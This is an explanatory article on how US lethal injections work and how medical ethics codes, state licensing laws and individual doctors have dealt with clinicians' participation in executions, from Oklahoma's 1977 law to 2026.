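# Medical participation in executions and how states worked around clinicians who refused

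## What a lethal injection requires and who regulates the people who do it

Lethal injection kills a prisoner with drugs delivered through a tube into a vein. Texas carried out the first one in late 1982, and it is now the usual method of execution in the United States. Nearly everything it requires comes from medicine, including the catheters, the tubing, the drugs and the skills of the people who handle them. But American medical bodies tell their members not to take part. Since 1980, the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest association of doctors, has called participation in an execution a violation of medical ethics, and it counts even advising or supervising the people who give the injection as participation (Alper, 2009, *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*). A state that wants to use lethal injection therefore has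 to find clinicians who will disregard the code or carry out the execution without them.

States are executing more people than they have for over a decade. The total rose from 25 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, Newsday (2026) reported, and 39 of those 47 were lethal injections. ABC News' *Florida is set for its 21st execution this year* (2026) counted 39 executions in 2026 by the end of November, compared with a modern peak of 98 in 1999. Florida then executed Ricardo Gonzalez by injection on 1 December. On 5 December an Army firing squad shot Nidal Hasan, the former major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, the U.S. Army announced in *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026). That brings the 2026 total to 41 so far, including 40 by injection and 21 in Florida. Florida has another execution set for 10 December.

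### The procedure

A state's corrections department works from an execution protocol, a written procedure that covers the drugs, doses, staff and steps. Protocols differ in detail, but the order of events varies little.

Staff first look for usable veins. Age, illness and past drug use make veins harder to enter, and the men executed in 2026 were 59 years old on average. Florida offers the prisoner an injection of hydroxyzine for anxiety, according to *Florida's execution method* on the blog fladeathpenalty.

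Officers then strap the prisoner to a gurney, and the IV team tries to insert a peripheral line, which is a catheter in a vein of the arm, hand, leg or foot. The team usually wants two, a primary line to carry the drugs and a backup in case the primary one blocks or slips out. This takes minutes if the prisoner has good veins, but the team may fail if the veins are bad. In Idaho in 2024, a team of three tried eight times to get a line into Thomas Creech, and the state gave up after more than 45 minutes. Scott McIntosh, a newspaper editor who watched, described in NPR's *Who performs a lethal injection in the U.S.?* how the team tried the right arm and hand, then the left arm, then the left leg and ankle, using a local anaesthetic and an alcohol wipe each time. At one point the leader went out to fetch smaller catheters.

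In some states, witnesses do not see the IV team at work. Tennessee keeps the blinds between the witness room and the execution chamber closed until the team has left, a rule that news organisations are contesting.

Someone also has to check the stock of drugs, draw the right dose of each into syringes and keep the syringes in order. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Justice Sotomayor Calls Secrecy Around Florida's Recent Spate of Executions*, the Florida corrections department's logs show that the sedative in four executions in August and September 2025 was more than six months past its expiry date. Joel Zivot, an anaesthesiologist at Emory University who reviewed the logs for a condemned prisoner, warned that expired drugs could prolong an execution.

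The people who push the syringes usually stand in another room, and the drugs reach the prisoner through tubing. This hides the executioners, but it also keeps them from seeing the prisoner's arm, which would swell if the catheter were displaced. The drug would then run into the flesh around the vein, and too little would reach the bloodstream.

Protocols that call for several drugs include a pause after the sedative so that somebody can check that the prisoner is unconscious before the remaining drugs are given. In Florida the warden makes that judgement "after consultation", the Miami Herald reported.

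If everything works, the part that witnesses see is short. *Florida carries out 21st execution in a record-setting year for the state* (Fischer and Boone, 2026) reports that at Gonzalez's execution the curtain went up at 10:59 p.m., he told the warden he had no last words, and the injection began immediately. The official time of death was 11:13. The last task is to pronounce death, which is commonly done by a doctor and commonly with a heart monitor. The AMA's code also counts pronouncing death as participation.

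### Three drugs, or one

The older method uses three drugs. An anaesthetic makes the prisoner unconscious, a paralytic stops the muscles from moving, and a potassium salt, traditionally potassium chloride, stops the heart. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Florida now uses 200 milligrams of etomidate, 1,000 milligrams of rocuronium bromide and 240 milliequivalents of potassium acetate.

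Of the three drugs, only the anaesthetic protects the prisoner from suffering. The paralytic blocks nerve signals to the muscles, including the breathing muscles, but doesn't affect the brain, so a prisoner who receives it while awake is fully aware of suffocating. Concentrated potassium chloride then burns as it moves through the veins. The prisoner still looks asleep, because the paralytic prevents grimacing, crying out or pulling at a strap. Alper points out that a paralysed prisoner cannot tell the staff that the anaesthetic has failed.

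The potassium would kill without a paralytic. The paralytic is there to prevent any visible movement, according to Mother Jones' *Florida Continues Its Execution Spree Despite Problematic Track Record* (2026), so the execution looks calm whether or not it is. It accounts for much of the cleanness that Edward Zakrzewski, whom Florida executed in July 2025, mentioned in his last words. He thanked the state for killing him in the most "cold, calculated, clean, humane, efficient way possible", according to the Tallahassee Democrat's *What it's like to witness an execution in Florida* (2026).

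According to Alper, states generally accept that giving these drugs to an unanaesthetised person would be cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment to the Constitution forbids. Their lawyers dispute how likely the anaesthetic is to fail.

In the one-drug method, staff give only a large overdose of an anaesthetic, much as a vet puts down an animal. Without a paralytic, a prisoner who is still conscious can show it, and there is no potassium to cause pain. Ohio was the first state to switch to this method, in November 2009, and Texas now uses it with pentobarbital, a barbiturate.

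Even a one-drug injection requires a vein. Texas staff struggled to find one in November 2026 for Reinaldo Dennes, who was 70. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports that Jeff Hood, the minister at his side, described him heaving, thrashing and begging the staff to kill him. Hood campaigns against the death penalty, which is a reason for some caution about his description, but not about the trouble with the vein. In Tennessee that September, Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital. Her lawyers believe the drug pooled in her arms and never properly entered her bloodstream.

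### Where a doctor is hardest to replace

People who are not doctors can do most of the work. Nurses and paramedics routinely insert peripheral lines, and pushing a syringe takes hardly any training. Idaho requires three years' experience in a job such as emergency medical technician, nurse or military corpsman. Texas requires less. At least one member of its drug team must have medical training, but that person can be a certified medical assistant or a phlebotomist (someone who draws blood). NPR reported that new members of the Texas team watch two executions and then work under supervision at two more.

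Anaesthetists train for years to judge whether a motionless person is deeply enough anaesthetised. Lawyers for prisoners have argued that a three-drug execution is constitutional only if someone with that skill is watching. Yet few states, if any, had doctors doing this when Alper surveyed the field in 2009. A state can give the job to a warden and still complete the execution, whether or not the prisoner feels pain.

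A central line is a catheter in a large vein of the neck, chest or groin. A team uses one when it cannot find a usable vein in the limbs. These larger veins lie too deep to see, so the operator has to find them by anatomy or ultrasound while avoiding the artery alongside and, in the chest, the nearby lung. Alper judges that placing a central line almost always takes a trained physician. The need for one also arises after easier methods have failed, when the prisoner is already on the gurney.

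When a team cannot find a vein, whether the execution goes ahead can depend on who is present. At one execution in Georgia the nurses could not find a vein, and a doctor who was there put in a central line. Idaho's protocol requires a physician to be present but bars that physician from taking part in any way, and the last known medical team there consisted of four emergency medical technicians and two nurses. Creech's execution ended when the team could not establish a line in his arms or legs. A willing doctor may also fail, as happened in Tennessee in May 2026. The team quickly got a primary line into Tony Carruthers but could not find a vein for the backup that the protocol required. A doctor then tried to put in a central line and failed, and the state called off the execution. By the count in Newsday, officials had halted six other executions since 2009, in Alabama, Idaho and Ohio,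 because nobody could establish a line.

So a state can do without an anaesthetist, at the prisoner's risk. It cannot do without a vein.

### Who can punish a clinician for taking part

Under the AMA's rule, "A physician must not participate in a legally authorized execution." But the AMA is a membership association, and the most it can do to a doctor who breaks the rule is expel them, which does not affect their right to practise. Only about a fifth of American doctors belonged to it when Alper wrote. State medical associations, many of which have similar rules, can also do no more than expel a member.

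A state medical board grants, suspends and revokes licences to practise medicine, and a doctor who loses a licence can no longer work as a doctor in that state. Nurses and paramedics answer to separate licensing agencies. The AMA's code therefore affects a doctor's livelihood only where a board will enforce it, and Alper, who reviewed the rules of all 50 states, found that few gave boards much basis for doing so. Of the 35 states with the death penalty in 2009, seven referred to the code in their statutes or regulations, some with qualifications. Tennessee adopted the whole code, but only so far as it did not conflict with state law. Maryland let its board consider the code without being bound by it.

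Everywhere else, a medical board would have had to use a general clause against departing from the profession's accepted practice. That charge would have been awkward to bring because having a doctor present was the accepted practice at executions. No medical board had ever disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection.

State legislatures create medical licensing boards and can narrow their powers, which they have done in several ways. Safe harbor laws forbid boards to discipline a professional for helping with an execution. Illinois passed one of the first after its board received a complaint in 1994 against doctors willing to help execute the serial killer John Wayne Gacy. Exclusionary statutes declare that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine, so medical regulation does not apply to it. At least eight states had such a statute by 2009. These statutes also cover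 people who are not doctors but perform a doctor's tasks at an execution, which makes it easier for states to carry out executions without a doctor.

A secrecy statute conceals the identity of execution staff, drug suppliers or both. It doesn't change a licensing board's powers, but a complaint must name the person it is about, and under the Illinois statute nobody could get that name, even through a lawsuit.

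Alper's counts are now 17 years old, and several of the states in them have since abolished the death penalty. Alper, then associate director of the Death Penalty Clinic at Berkeley's law school, was also arguing that boards should leave these doctors alone, since a doctor who takes part may spare the prisoner pain. The legal finding does not depend on that argument. Where a state's death penalty law provides for a doctor at executions, a board that punishes the doctor is working against the legislature that created the board.

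Specialty boards, such as the American Board of Anesthesiology, are private bodies that certify specialists. They are outside this chain of command and have no power over licences, but most hospitals require their certification. An anaesthetist who loses it can still legally practise but may find very few places to do so. A law that restrains only the state's licensing boards does not protect against that loss.

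## 1977 to 1994: medical and nursing codes forbid taking part

Doctors first refused to help with lethal injection before any state had adopted it. In the autumn of 1976 Bill Wiseman, a Republican member of the Oklahoma House of Representatives, asked his own doctor how the state might execute people less brutally than in the electric chair. Wiseman had just voted to restore the state's death penalty. He admitted in *The invention of lethal injection* (2001) that he had thought it wrong but feared losing his seat, and that a gentler method let him live with the vote. His doctor, who was president of the Oklahoma Medical Association that year, took the question to its board. The board replied that no licensed doctor could help devise a method of execution, even intellectually, because a doctor's first duty is to do no harm.

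Wiseman grumbled to colleagues that he would have to ask a vet. Then, in February 1977, Jay Chapman, the state's medical examiner, telephoned him. Chapman thought the association's refusal was silly. Wiseman warned him that he might be risking his professional standing. Chapman answered, in Wiseman's paraphrase, "To hell with them; let's do this", and dictated a sentence that Wiseman took down on a legal pad. It called for a fast-acting barbiturate and a paralytic to be given through a saline drip in the prisoner's arm.

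Chapman was a forensic pathologist, so designing executions was well outside his field. He wanted prisoners to die at least as humanely as animals did, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Citing Innocence, Misconduct, Creator of Lethal Injection Protocol Calls Death Penalty Problematic*. But he told the campaign group Human Rights Watch, "I didn't do any research." He relied on his memory of having had an anaesthetic, and he picked two drugs so that if one failed to kill the prisoner, the other would. He later wrote the corrections department's protocol too, and added potassium chloride as a third drug. According to *Development of Lethal Injection Protocols*, he answered "Why not?" when Human Rights Watch asked him why he had added it.

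One other doctor, Stanley Deutsch, helped. He headed the anaesthesiology department at the state's medical school. His friend Bill Dawson, a state senator worried about the cost of replacing Oklahoma's broken electric chair, showed him Chapman's wording, and Deutsch wrote back that the drugs would be a "rapidly pleasant way of producing unconsciousness". Human Rights Watch found no sign that the legislators consulted any other medical expert. Oklahoma passed the law in 1977, and Texas passed its own the next day.

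The association represented the state's organised doctors, but its refusal delayed Wiseman by a few months at most, because he needed only one doctor who disagreed.

### A short rule with an exception

By January 1980 Idaho and New Mexico had passed similar laws, though no state had yet used one. That month, in *Ethics of Medical Participation in Capital Punishment by Intravenous Drug Injection*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Curran and Casscells (1980) argued that the Hippocratic tradition ruled out the jobs a doctor might do, from ordering and preparing the drugs to pronouncing death. They also thought it improper for a doctor to train someone else to do the work.

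They objected most strongly to a doctor standing by to monitor the prisoner, because Oklahoma's statute required staff to keep the drugs flowing until a licensed physician pronounced death.

Curran and Casscells also worried that juries would hand down more death sentences if the method seemed kinder. A Tulsa reporter had raised the same concern with Wiseman while his bill was pending. Wiseman came to believe it, and wrote in 2001 that many of the people executed since then would probably have lived if juries had still been squeamish. Neither he nor Curran and Casscells had evidence for this beyond its plausibility.

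The AMA adopted its rule in July 1980. It reasoned that the profession exists to save life wherever it can, so a doctor "should not be a participant in a legally authorized execution". The rule did not define a participant. It still allowed doctors to determine or certify death wherever the law provided for it, as Human Rights Watch's *Medical Responses to Physician Participation in Executions* records. A doctor in Oklahoma could therefore do what the statute required of doctors without breaking the 1980 rule.

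The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, followed in 1981 with a resolution against doctors taking part that also made an exception for certifying death. Its secretary general added that acting as an executioner "is not the practice of medicine", meaning that executions did not need doctors. American legislatures later used the same idea in their exclusionary statutes for the opposite purpose, to make it easier for doctors to take part.

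Texas carried out the first lethal injection on 7 December 1982, executing Charles Brooks for the murder of a car mechanic. The injection began at 12:09 a.m., and Brooks was dead by 12:16. Dick Reavis, a journalist who witnessed it, wrote that the men who prepared the execution were not physicians, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty-four Years Ago, the First Person Died by Lethal Injection* (2016). But Time's *A "More Palatable" Way of Killing* reports that two doctors were standing by, and the Washington Examiner's *Texas prisoner becomes first to die by needle* (2009) reports that the team could not find a suitable vein and had to get help from a doctor.

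Texas's dose of anaesthetic was partly an accident. A Louisiana prison pharmacist recalled asking his Texas counterpart why Texas used five grams when other states used two. The Texan laughed and said he had only a five-gram vial for the first execution, and using all of it spared him the paperwork on the three grams that would have been left over.

Brooks had agreed with Reavis to shake his head if he felt pain. His head moved from side to side, but Reavis could not tell whether this was the signal.

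### The list of 1992

The American Nurses Association adopted its own rule in 1983, followed by the American College of Physicians in 1984 and the American Public Health Association in 1985. Like the AMA, they left open what counted as taking part, including whether a doctor who helped to find a vein, as one did at Brooks's execution, was a participant.

Illinois executed Charles Walker on 12 September 1990, and three physicians reportedly set up the intravenous line. Amnesty International's *Medical letter-writing action* (1990) called this the first known time that doctors had assisted so directly. Illinois kept the doctors' names secret. The execution prompted the American College of Physicians to ask the AMA to define participation, and the AMA's ethics council did so in a report that the association adopted in December 1992.

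The report replaced a general ban with a list of prohibited acts, including selecting injection sites, starting lines, preparing drugs and monitoring vital signs. The list also covers inspecting, testing or maintaining "lethal injection devices". Between 1979 and 1990, a self-taught supplier named Fred Leuchter sold such devices to 17 states. He built them in his basement, and they pushed the syringes automatically.

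The report also withdrew half of the 1980 exception. Doctors could still *certify* death, which means confirming a death that somebody else has already declared, but they could no longer *determine* it, which means watching the prisoner's condition and finding the moment of death. At the time, 23 states required a physician to determine or pronounce death at executions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Medical Ethics and Physician Involvement*. Although the AMA had changed its position on determining death, it said in a statement that Human Rights Watch published in 1994 that its opinion "has not wavered over time".

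### What Opinion 9.7.3 forbids and allows

The AMA has revised the rule several times since, and it is now Opinion 9.7.3 of the Code of Medical Ethics. The 1980 phrase "should not" has become "must not". The American Medical Association's *Capital Punishment* defines participation as an action in any of three categories:

- an action that would directly cause the prisoner's death, such as injecting the drugs;
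- an action that would assist, supervise or contribute to another person's ability to cause the death directly;
- an action that could automatically cause an execution to be carried out, which would cover switching on a machine like Leuchter's.

The second category is by far the widest, and most of the acts on the 1992 list fall under it. The AMA describes the list as incomplete, so an act that isn't on it may still count as participation.

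It then lists what doctors may do. They may testify at trial about the defendant's medical history and mental state, even when the prosecution is seeking the death penalty. They may certify death after someone else has declared it. They may watch an execution as private individuals, including at the prisoner's request. Before the execution, they may relieve the prisoner's acute suffering and give a tranquilliser if the prisoner asks for one. They may remove organs for donation only if the prisoner decided to donate before conviction and staff have moved the body out of the death chamber. They may not suggest changing the method of execution to keep the organs usable.

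### Cases near the line

A doctor who tells a prison official over the telephone whether an execution dose is large enough is participating, because the AMA's definition of participation includes both technical advice and consultation with the injection staff. Chapman's dictation and Deutsch's letter would both break the AMA's present rule, which is as strict as the Oklahoma board was in 1976.

People with no medical training have written many of the protocols, and the strictness of the AMA's rule may be one reason. In 1998 Tennessee gave the job to a committee of corrections staff, none of whom had a medical or scientific background, and they copied what Indiana and Texas did. The rule can't be the whole explanation, though. Human Rights Watch describes state after state that simply copied its neighbours, and Oklahoma is the only state where it describes anyone asking a medical body for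 help and being turned down.

The AMA's rules are less clear about expert evidence on an execution protocol. Its list of permitted testimony covers the prisoner's history, diagnosis and mental state, but not the drugs. An anaesthetist who tells a court that a dose might leave the prisoner awake is usually trying to stop an execution, but the state can use that testimony to choose a better dose.

The AMA forbids doctors from monitoring vital signs at an execution "on site or remotely", and specifically mentions electrocardiograms. Human Rights Watch argues that a doctor who only reads a heart monitor in the next room is in effect giving orders, because to report that the heart is still beating is to tell the staff to carry on. The argument holds for a doctor who is there to establish death, but it fits less well if the doctor is checking that the prisoner is unconscious and would stop the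 execution if not. Some doctors give this check as one of their reasons for taking part, but the AMA forbids both roles.

Idaho's rule requires a physician to be present at an execution but take no part in it. No physician can do both under the AMA's definition, which counts "attending or observing an execution as a physician" as participation. The AMA's rule allows a doctor to sit in the witness room as the prisoner's friend, but not to attend at the state's request in case something goes wrong, even if nothing does.

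A doctor who declares a prisoner dead takes part in the execution, because the doctor might find a heartbeat and the staff would then give more drugs. Confirming the death and signing the certificate after someone else has declared it does not count as taking part. An AMA press release of July 2006, which the Death Penalty Information Center reproduces, lists declaring death among the forbidden acts.

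The AMA allows a tranquilliser before an execution if the prisoner asks for it to relieve anxiety, but not if it is "part of the execution procedure". Florida's hydroxyzine injection fits both descriptions. A prisoner who accepts it may badly want it, but the state offers it as a step in its routine. On a strict reading, the doctor who prescribes it is participating in the execution.

**Treating a prisoner who is too ill to execute.** In 1986 the Supreme Court held, in *Ford v. Wainwright*, that executing a mentally incompetent prisoner violates the Eighth Amendment. A psychiatrist who treats such a prisoner successfully may therefore make the execution possible. The AMA forbids treatment to restore competence unless the state has first commuted the sentence, but allows treatment to reduce extreme suffering from psychosis. The same drug may serve both purposes, so the rule depends on the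 doctor's purpose and on how badly the prisoner is suffering.

Some prison psychiatrists would go further and treat any patient with symptoms, whatever the legal result. Human Rights Watch thinks this ignores the execution that everyone involved knows will follow, and would limit the exception to extreme suffering or immediate danger to life. A prisoner who is mutilating himself because of a delusion would qualify. The AMA's wording is similar but doesn't mention danger to life.

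*Assessing* competence divides psychiatrists more sharply. The 1992 report postponed the question, and the AMA answered it in a second report, adopted in June 1995. Under it, doctors may examine the prisoner and testify about diagnosis, but a judge or hearing officer must decide whether the prisoner is competent. The psychiatrists Freedman and Halpern attacked that report in *The Erosion of Ethics and Morality in Medicine* as a retreat from medical ethics. Some forensic psychiatrists defend such assessments by arguing that they are working for the court and not acting as doctors. Human Rights Watch makes the good point that a doctor who picks out injection sites could claim the same.

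### How the other professions' rules differ

Nurses have the strictest American rule. *Capital Punishment and Nurses’ Participation in Capital Punishment* (Stokes, 2024) sets out the American Nurses Association's current position, which bars nurses from assessing the prisoner, preparing drugs, inserting the catheter, monitoring, or pronouncing death. They also may not train less qualified staff to do these things. Nurses may give comfort care, including pain control, if a prisoner asks for it, and may watch an execution if they do not present themselves as nurses.

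Since 2016 the American Nurses Association has also opposed the death penalty itself. The Death Penalty Information Center's *American Nurses Association Adopts Position Statement Against Capital Punishment* reports that the statement's drafters had supported capital punishment until they began their research. The association now asks nurses to consider that their absence from executions may help turn the public against the practice, a reason the AMA has never given its members.

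The World Medical Association is nearly as strict about its members' conduct but more cautious about the death penalty itself. It supports a worldwide moratorium on executions, but it acknowledges in the *WMA Statement on the United Nations Resolution for a Moratorium* that views in some members' countries prevent it from opposing the death penalty outright. The *WMA Resolution on Prohibition of Physician Participation in Capital Punishment* (2018) condemns physicians' participation at any step, including planning and training. Its current recommendations do not include the exception for certifying death that the association made in 1981.

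Emergency medical technicians (EMTs) and paramedics have the weakest rule, although states often rely on them to insert the lines. In *New Position Statement Opposes EMS Participation in Executions* (2010), the National Association of Emergency Medical Technicians (NAEMT) explained that it took up the question because a state affiliate feared a new law would force its members to take part. Its statement, *EMT or Paramedic Participation in Capital Punishment* (2010), opposes inserting catheters, preparing or injecting drugs, and monitoring the prisoner. But it does not mention training other people or pronouncing death, and NAEMT concedes in it that "we cannot forbid an EMT from participating".

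Prison doctors have a further reason to refuse, because the condemned prisoner may be their patient. The American College of Correctional Physicians' *Non-Participation in Executions*, adopted in 2014, argues that prisoners already tend to see medical staff as subordinate to the authorities, and that helping with an execution would make it harder to care for everyone else in the prison. The college tells its members not to give technical advice, help obtain drugs or do hands-on work for an execution.

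Psychiatrists use the AMA's rule. The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Capital Punishment* (2017) reproduces an older version, which has "should not" where the AMA now has "must not".

The American Society of Anesthesiologists also deferred to the AMA. It took no position on capital punishment because capital punishment is not a medical practice, according to *Group wants ban on role of physician in executions*. In 2006 the society's president, Orin Guidry, urged members to "steer clear" of executions. The Los Angeles Times' *Anesthesiologists Advised to Avoid Executions* (2006) quotes his message: "Lethal injection was not anesthesiology's idea." His statement is fair to the specialty as a whole, though Deutsch headed an anesthesiology department when he endorsed the method.

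Under these rules, a doctor could certify a death at an execution only after someone who was neither a doctor nor a nurse had declared it.

### The AMA's reasons, and what the rule cannot do

The American Medical Association (AMA) leaves every doctor free to support the death penalty but objects to the use of medicine for killing, whether or not the killing is just. *AMA to Supreme Court*, the association's account of a brief it filed there, traces the rule to the Hippocratic Oath, in which doctors swore not to give a lethal drug or "advise such a plan". Human Rights Watch writes that the World Medical Association produced its first ethical declarations after the Nazi doctors' crimes and meant them to bind doctors even when the state wanted something else. On this view, people can trust doctors only if doctors do not use their skills to harm people for the state.

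Staying neutral lets the AMA address members who disagree about executions, but it also rules out some arguments. The AMA can't object, as Curran and Casscells did, that a gentler method will lead to more death sentences, because that is an objection only if more death sentences are bad. The AMA also still needs an answer for the doctor who accepts that the execution will happen anyway and wants to make it less painful. It has to say that the profession's integrity matters more than the pain one prisoner might be spared.

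Abraham Halpern, who with Freedman had criticised the 1995 report, thought the neutral position could not work. In *AMA Wrong on Capital Punishment*, he pointed out that doctors still took part in executions and that medical ethics committees had never disciplined any of them. He wrote that many doctors felt bound by their country's laws as well as their profession's ethics, and that few would defy the law. He dismissed the AMA's position as "mere lip service" and argued that only a moratorium, and eventually abolition, would keep doctors out of executions.

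Many state laws were at odds with the medical codes. When 38 states had the death penalty, 17 of them required a physician at executions and another 18 permitted one, according to *Lethal Injection and Physicians*. The AMA could not change those laws by amending its own code. A California bill would have forbidden the corrections department to use a physician at an execution, putting the duty on the state instead of on the doctor.

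## 1982 to 2006: doctors who took part and the reasons they gave

The two doctors at the first lethal injection, Ralph Gray and Bascom Bentley, had agreed only to pronounce death, which the AMA's rule then allowed. But the execution team persuaded Gray, the medical director of the state's prisons, to examine the prisoner, Charles Brooks, and show them the best place for the needle. According to Atul Gawande's *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006), both doctors still refused to advise on the injection itself. The warden then mixed all the drugs, and they clotted into a white sludge that would not go through the syringe. One of the doctors reportedly said, "I could have told you that." When Gray went to pronounce Brooks dead, he found him alive, and the doctors suggested allowing time for more of the drugs to run in.

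### What doctors did at executions

*Breach of Trust* (1994) was the most thorough early attempt to find out what doctors did at executions. Human Rights Watch produced it jointly with the American College of Physicians, Physicians for Human Rights and the National Coalition to Abolish the Death Penalty. Human Rights Watch and the coalition opposed the death penalty outright and the other two took no position, so the four groups agreed not to address whether it should exist. They read every state's death penalty law, asked each corrections department for its written procedures, surveyed every state medical association, and interviewed doctors and people who had witnessed executions. Some departments would not cooperate, including Alabama's, which refused to hand over its regulations or to put its reasons in writing.

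Of the 36 states with the death penalty, all but two mentioned a doctor in their statutes, and at least 28 required one to be present. The statutes were often vague, but corrections departments had specific regulations. Oklahoma's law required only that the prison invite a physician, while its regulations required that physician to inspect the catheter and make sure that fluid would flow into the vein. Arizona also invited a physician, whose job was to run the heart monitor.

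The interviews showed that doctors did things the AMA had specifically forbidden in 1992. In Nevada, the state prison's medical director examined the prisoner's veins during the week of the execution and prescribed the three drugs. Doctors also took part in executions that needed no medical skill. When Alabama electrocuted Horace Dunkins in 1989, two doctors came in after the first shock, found a strong heartbeat and told an official he was still alive. They returned to the witness room, and the staff started the generator again.

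These accounts show that doctors did these things, but not how often. The study's survey of medical associations is more systematic, and it suggests that the profession paid little attention. Of the associations in the 36 states, only ten had a written policy against taking part, and only ten knew what their state's law said about doctors at executions. Twelve said they would punish a member who took part. The AMA had written to every licensing board in 1991 that taking part was a serious violation of ethics, apparently without effect.

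Medical groups had more success with the federal government. In 1992 the Justice Department proposed requiring a doctor to attend every federal execution and pronounce death. The department dropped both requirements after the AMA and others objected, but it declined to bar willing doctors.

### What happened to prison doctors who refused

Human Rights Watch knew of no doctor who had lost a job for refusing to help with an execution, but some had faced other consequences. Ron Shansky, the medical director of Illinois's prisons, had a clause in his contract that exempted him from executions. When state officials preparing for a lethal injection asked him about the drugs and doses, he refused to answer. This was evidently the execution of Charles Walker in 1990, for which the state found three other doctors. A new corrections director then made Shansky give up the clause in exchange for a spoken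 promise, and he later left the job.

Kim Thorburn, a doctor at San Quentin prison in California, had taken the job on the condition that she would not take part in executions. The prison's administration censured her in 1982 for speaking publicly against Brooks's execution. Some years later she ranked highest on the state's hiring list for chief medical officers, but prison after prison passed her over. She then overheard a warden refer to "that doctor and her problem with the death penalty", reported the remark to the warden's superior, and got a promotion the next day. The California Medical Association had meanwhile backed a bill to protect state doctors who refused, but the corrections department lobbied successfully against it.

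### How many doctors would have helped

Two surveys suggest that states had many doctors to choose from. Farber, Davis and colleagues (2000), in *Physicians' attitudes about involvement in lethal injection for capital punishment*, asked physicians whether they found eight actions acceptable, all of which the AMA forbids doctors to perform at a lethal injection. Most respondents approved of most of the eight. Litton (2013), in *Physician Participation in Executions, the Morality of Capital Punishment*, reports that about a third approved of all of them.

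Doctors may approve of a colleague doing something they would not do themselves, so the next survey asked about their own willingness. In *Physicians' Willingness To Participate in the Process of Lethal Injection*, Farber, Aboff and colleagues (2001) surveyed a random sample of 1,000 practising American physicians. Of those who replied, 41 per cent said they would do at least one of the eight forbidden acts, and 25 per cent said they would do five or more. Only 3 per cent knew of any guidelines on the subject.

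The 41 per cent includes doctors who would do only the mildest of the eight acts, so the 25 per cent is the better guide to how many might have served on an execution team. Doctors with strong views may also have been more likely to reply, and answering yes on a questionnaire did not commit anyone to taking part. But a state needs very few doctors, so even a much smaller share would have been enough.

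The 3 per cent matters more for judging the codes, because a rule cannot restrain people who have never heard of it. Emanuel and Bienen (2001) noted in *Physician Participation in Executions*, an editorial published with the survey, that the willing doctors mostly cited a sense of duty as citizens.

### Dr. A, Dr. B and Carlo Musso

Gawande, a surgeon and writer, located 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions. Four doctors and a nurse, who together had helped with at least 45 executions, agreed to talk. None was a zealot for the death penalty. Most said they had gradually found themselves in the role.

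The doctor whom Gawande calls Dr. A was a specialist in internal medicine and critical care, almost 60, in a small town with a maximum-security prison. The warden, who was his patient, asked him to see prisoners occasionally at the prison clinic. Dr. A agreed, although it paid less than his practice. A year or two later the warden asked for help with executions. Dr. A would only have to watch a heart monitor. His wife disliked the idea, but he thought that the warden and the town needed him, that the courts had lawfully ordered the sentence, and that the punishment did not seem wrong for the crimes.

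At his first execution, Dr. A stood behind a curtain, saw the heartbeat slow and stop, and signalled to another doctor to go out and confirm the death. At three later executions, the technicians could not find a vein and gave up after half an hour. The warden had no plan for this, and the team asked Dr. A to try because he had placed many intravenous lines.

The doctor found a vein in two of the prisoners but not in the third, so he decided on a central line under the collarbone. He explained each step to the prisoner, put on a sterile gown and gloves, cleaned the skin with antiseptic and injected a local anaesthetic. When Gawande asked why he had bothered with antiseptic, he said, "Habit." Then he went back behind the curtain to watch the monitor.

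At another execution, the prisoner's heart still had a rhythm after all three injections, and the team looked to Dr. A. Another source told Gawande that Dr. A had ordered more potassium. Dr. A denied this and thought another doctor might have given the order.

Dr. A did not learn of the AMA's rule until after the state called him to testify about its executions and the local newspaper printed the story. Somebody pasted a sign reading "THE KILLER DOCTOR" to his clinic door, and somebody filed a challenge to his licence. The medical board upheld the licence under a state law that allowed doctors to take part, but he quit anyway. He still defended what he had done, but said that if he had known the AMA's position, "I never would have gotten involved."

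Dr. B, a family doctor who had attended about 30 executions, was more careful. He started when the state used the electric chair, after two doctors had quit because they kept hearing heartbeats when they went in to check. He agreed only to pronounce death. After his first execution he went to a library and found the AMA's rule, which still allowed this, and it reassured him enough to carry on. He also used the rule to limit his role. When the state changed to lethal injection, he had the staff move him away from the heart monitor, and he refused to help when they asked him about veins and doses.

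Dr. B could keep to his narrow role only because the team found other people to do what he refused to do. He was glad it did, because he doubted that anyone could carry out the injections competently without doctors and nurses, and he would not have attended if they hadn't been there.

Carlo Musso, an emergency physician in Georgia whose company provides medical care in prisons, was the one doctor who let Gawande use his name. Musso opposes the death penalty, but he regards a condemned prisoner much as he would a patient dying of cancer. "Instead of a carcinoma, that individual's dying of a court order," he says in a video described in BioEdge's *A doctor at the centre of the capital punishment debate*. On this view, the doctor cannot prevent the death in either case, and staying away would mean abandoning a dying person. Musso knew he was breaking the AMA's rule.

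Gawande was not persuaded. "I have always regarded involvement in executions by physicians and nurses as wrong," he wrote, in a passage quoted on the blog *Med Ethics* (2006).

### The case for taking part

Some years before Gawande's interviews, *To Comfort Always* (Baum, 2001) developed the same comparison between a condemned prisoner and a dying patient into a full argument. Kenneth Baum, who trained as both a doctor and a lawyer, pointed out that medicine does not always try to preserve life. Doctors turn off ventilators, and they give dying patients enough morphine to stop the pain even when it will also shorten their lives. He argued that by the time a doctor enters the execution chamber, the prisoner has run out of appeals and is, for practical purposes, terminally ill, so the doctor can't prevent the death but can make sure that it doesn't hurt.

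Baum believed a doctor should take part only if the prisoner didn't object. He would assume that a prisoner who said nothing consented, because he thought a reasonable person would want a doctor there.

As evidence that prisoners needed this help, Baum listed executions carried out by technicians that had gone wrong. In Texas in 1985, technicians spent 45 minutes sticking needles into Stephen Morin's arms and leg. In 1988, also in Texas, a syringe came loose and sprayed the drugs towards the witnesses. But Baum also listed Walker's execution in Illinois, where a kink in the tubing and a badly placed line slowed the drugs, even though three doctors had set up the line. The list therefore shows that executions go wrong, but not that doctors would have prevented the problems.

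The comparison with a dying patient also fits some tasks better than others. Baum wrote that the death never depends on the doctor. That is true of a doctor who checks that the prisoner is unconscious before the paralytic goes in. It is much less clearly true of Dr. A, because he put in the central line after the technicians had given up, whereas a tumour will kill a dying patient even if no one can find a vein.

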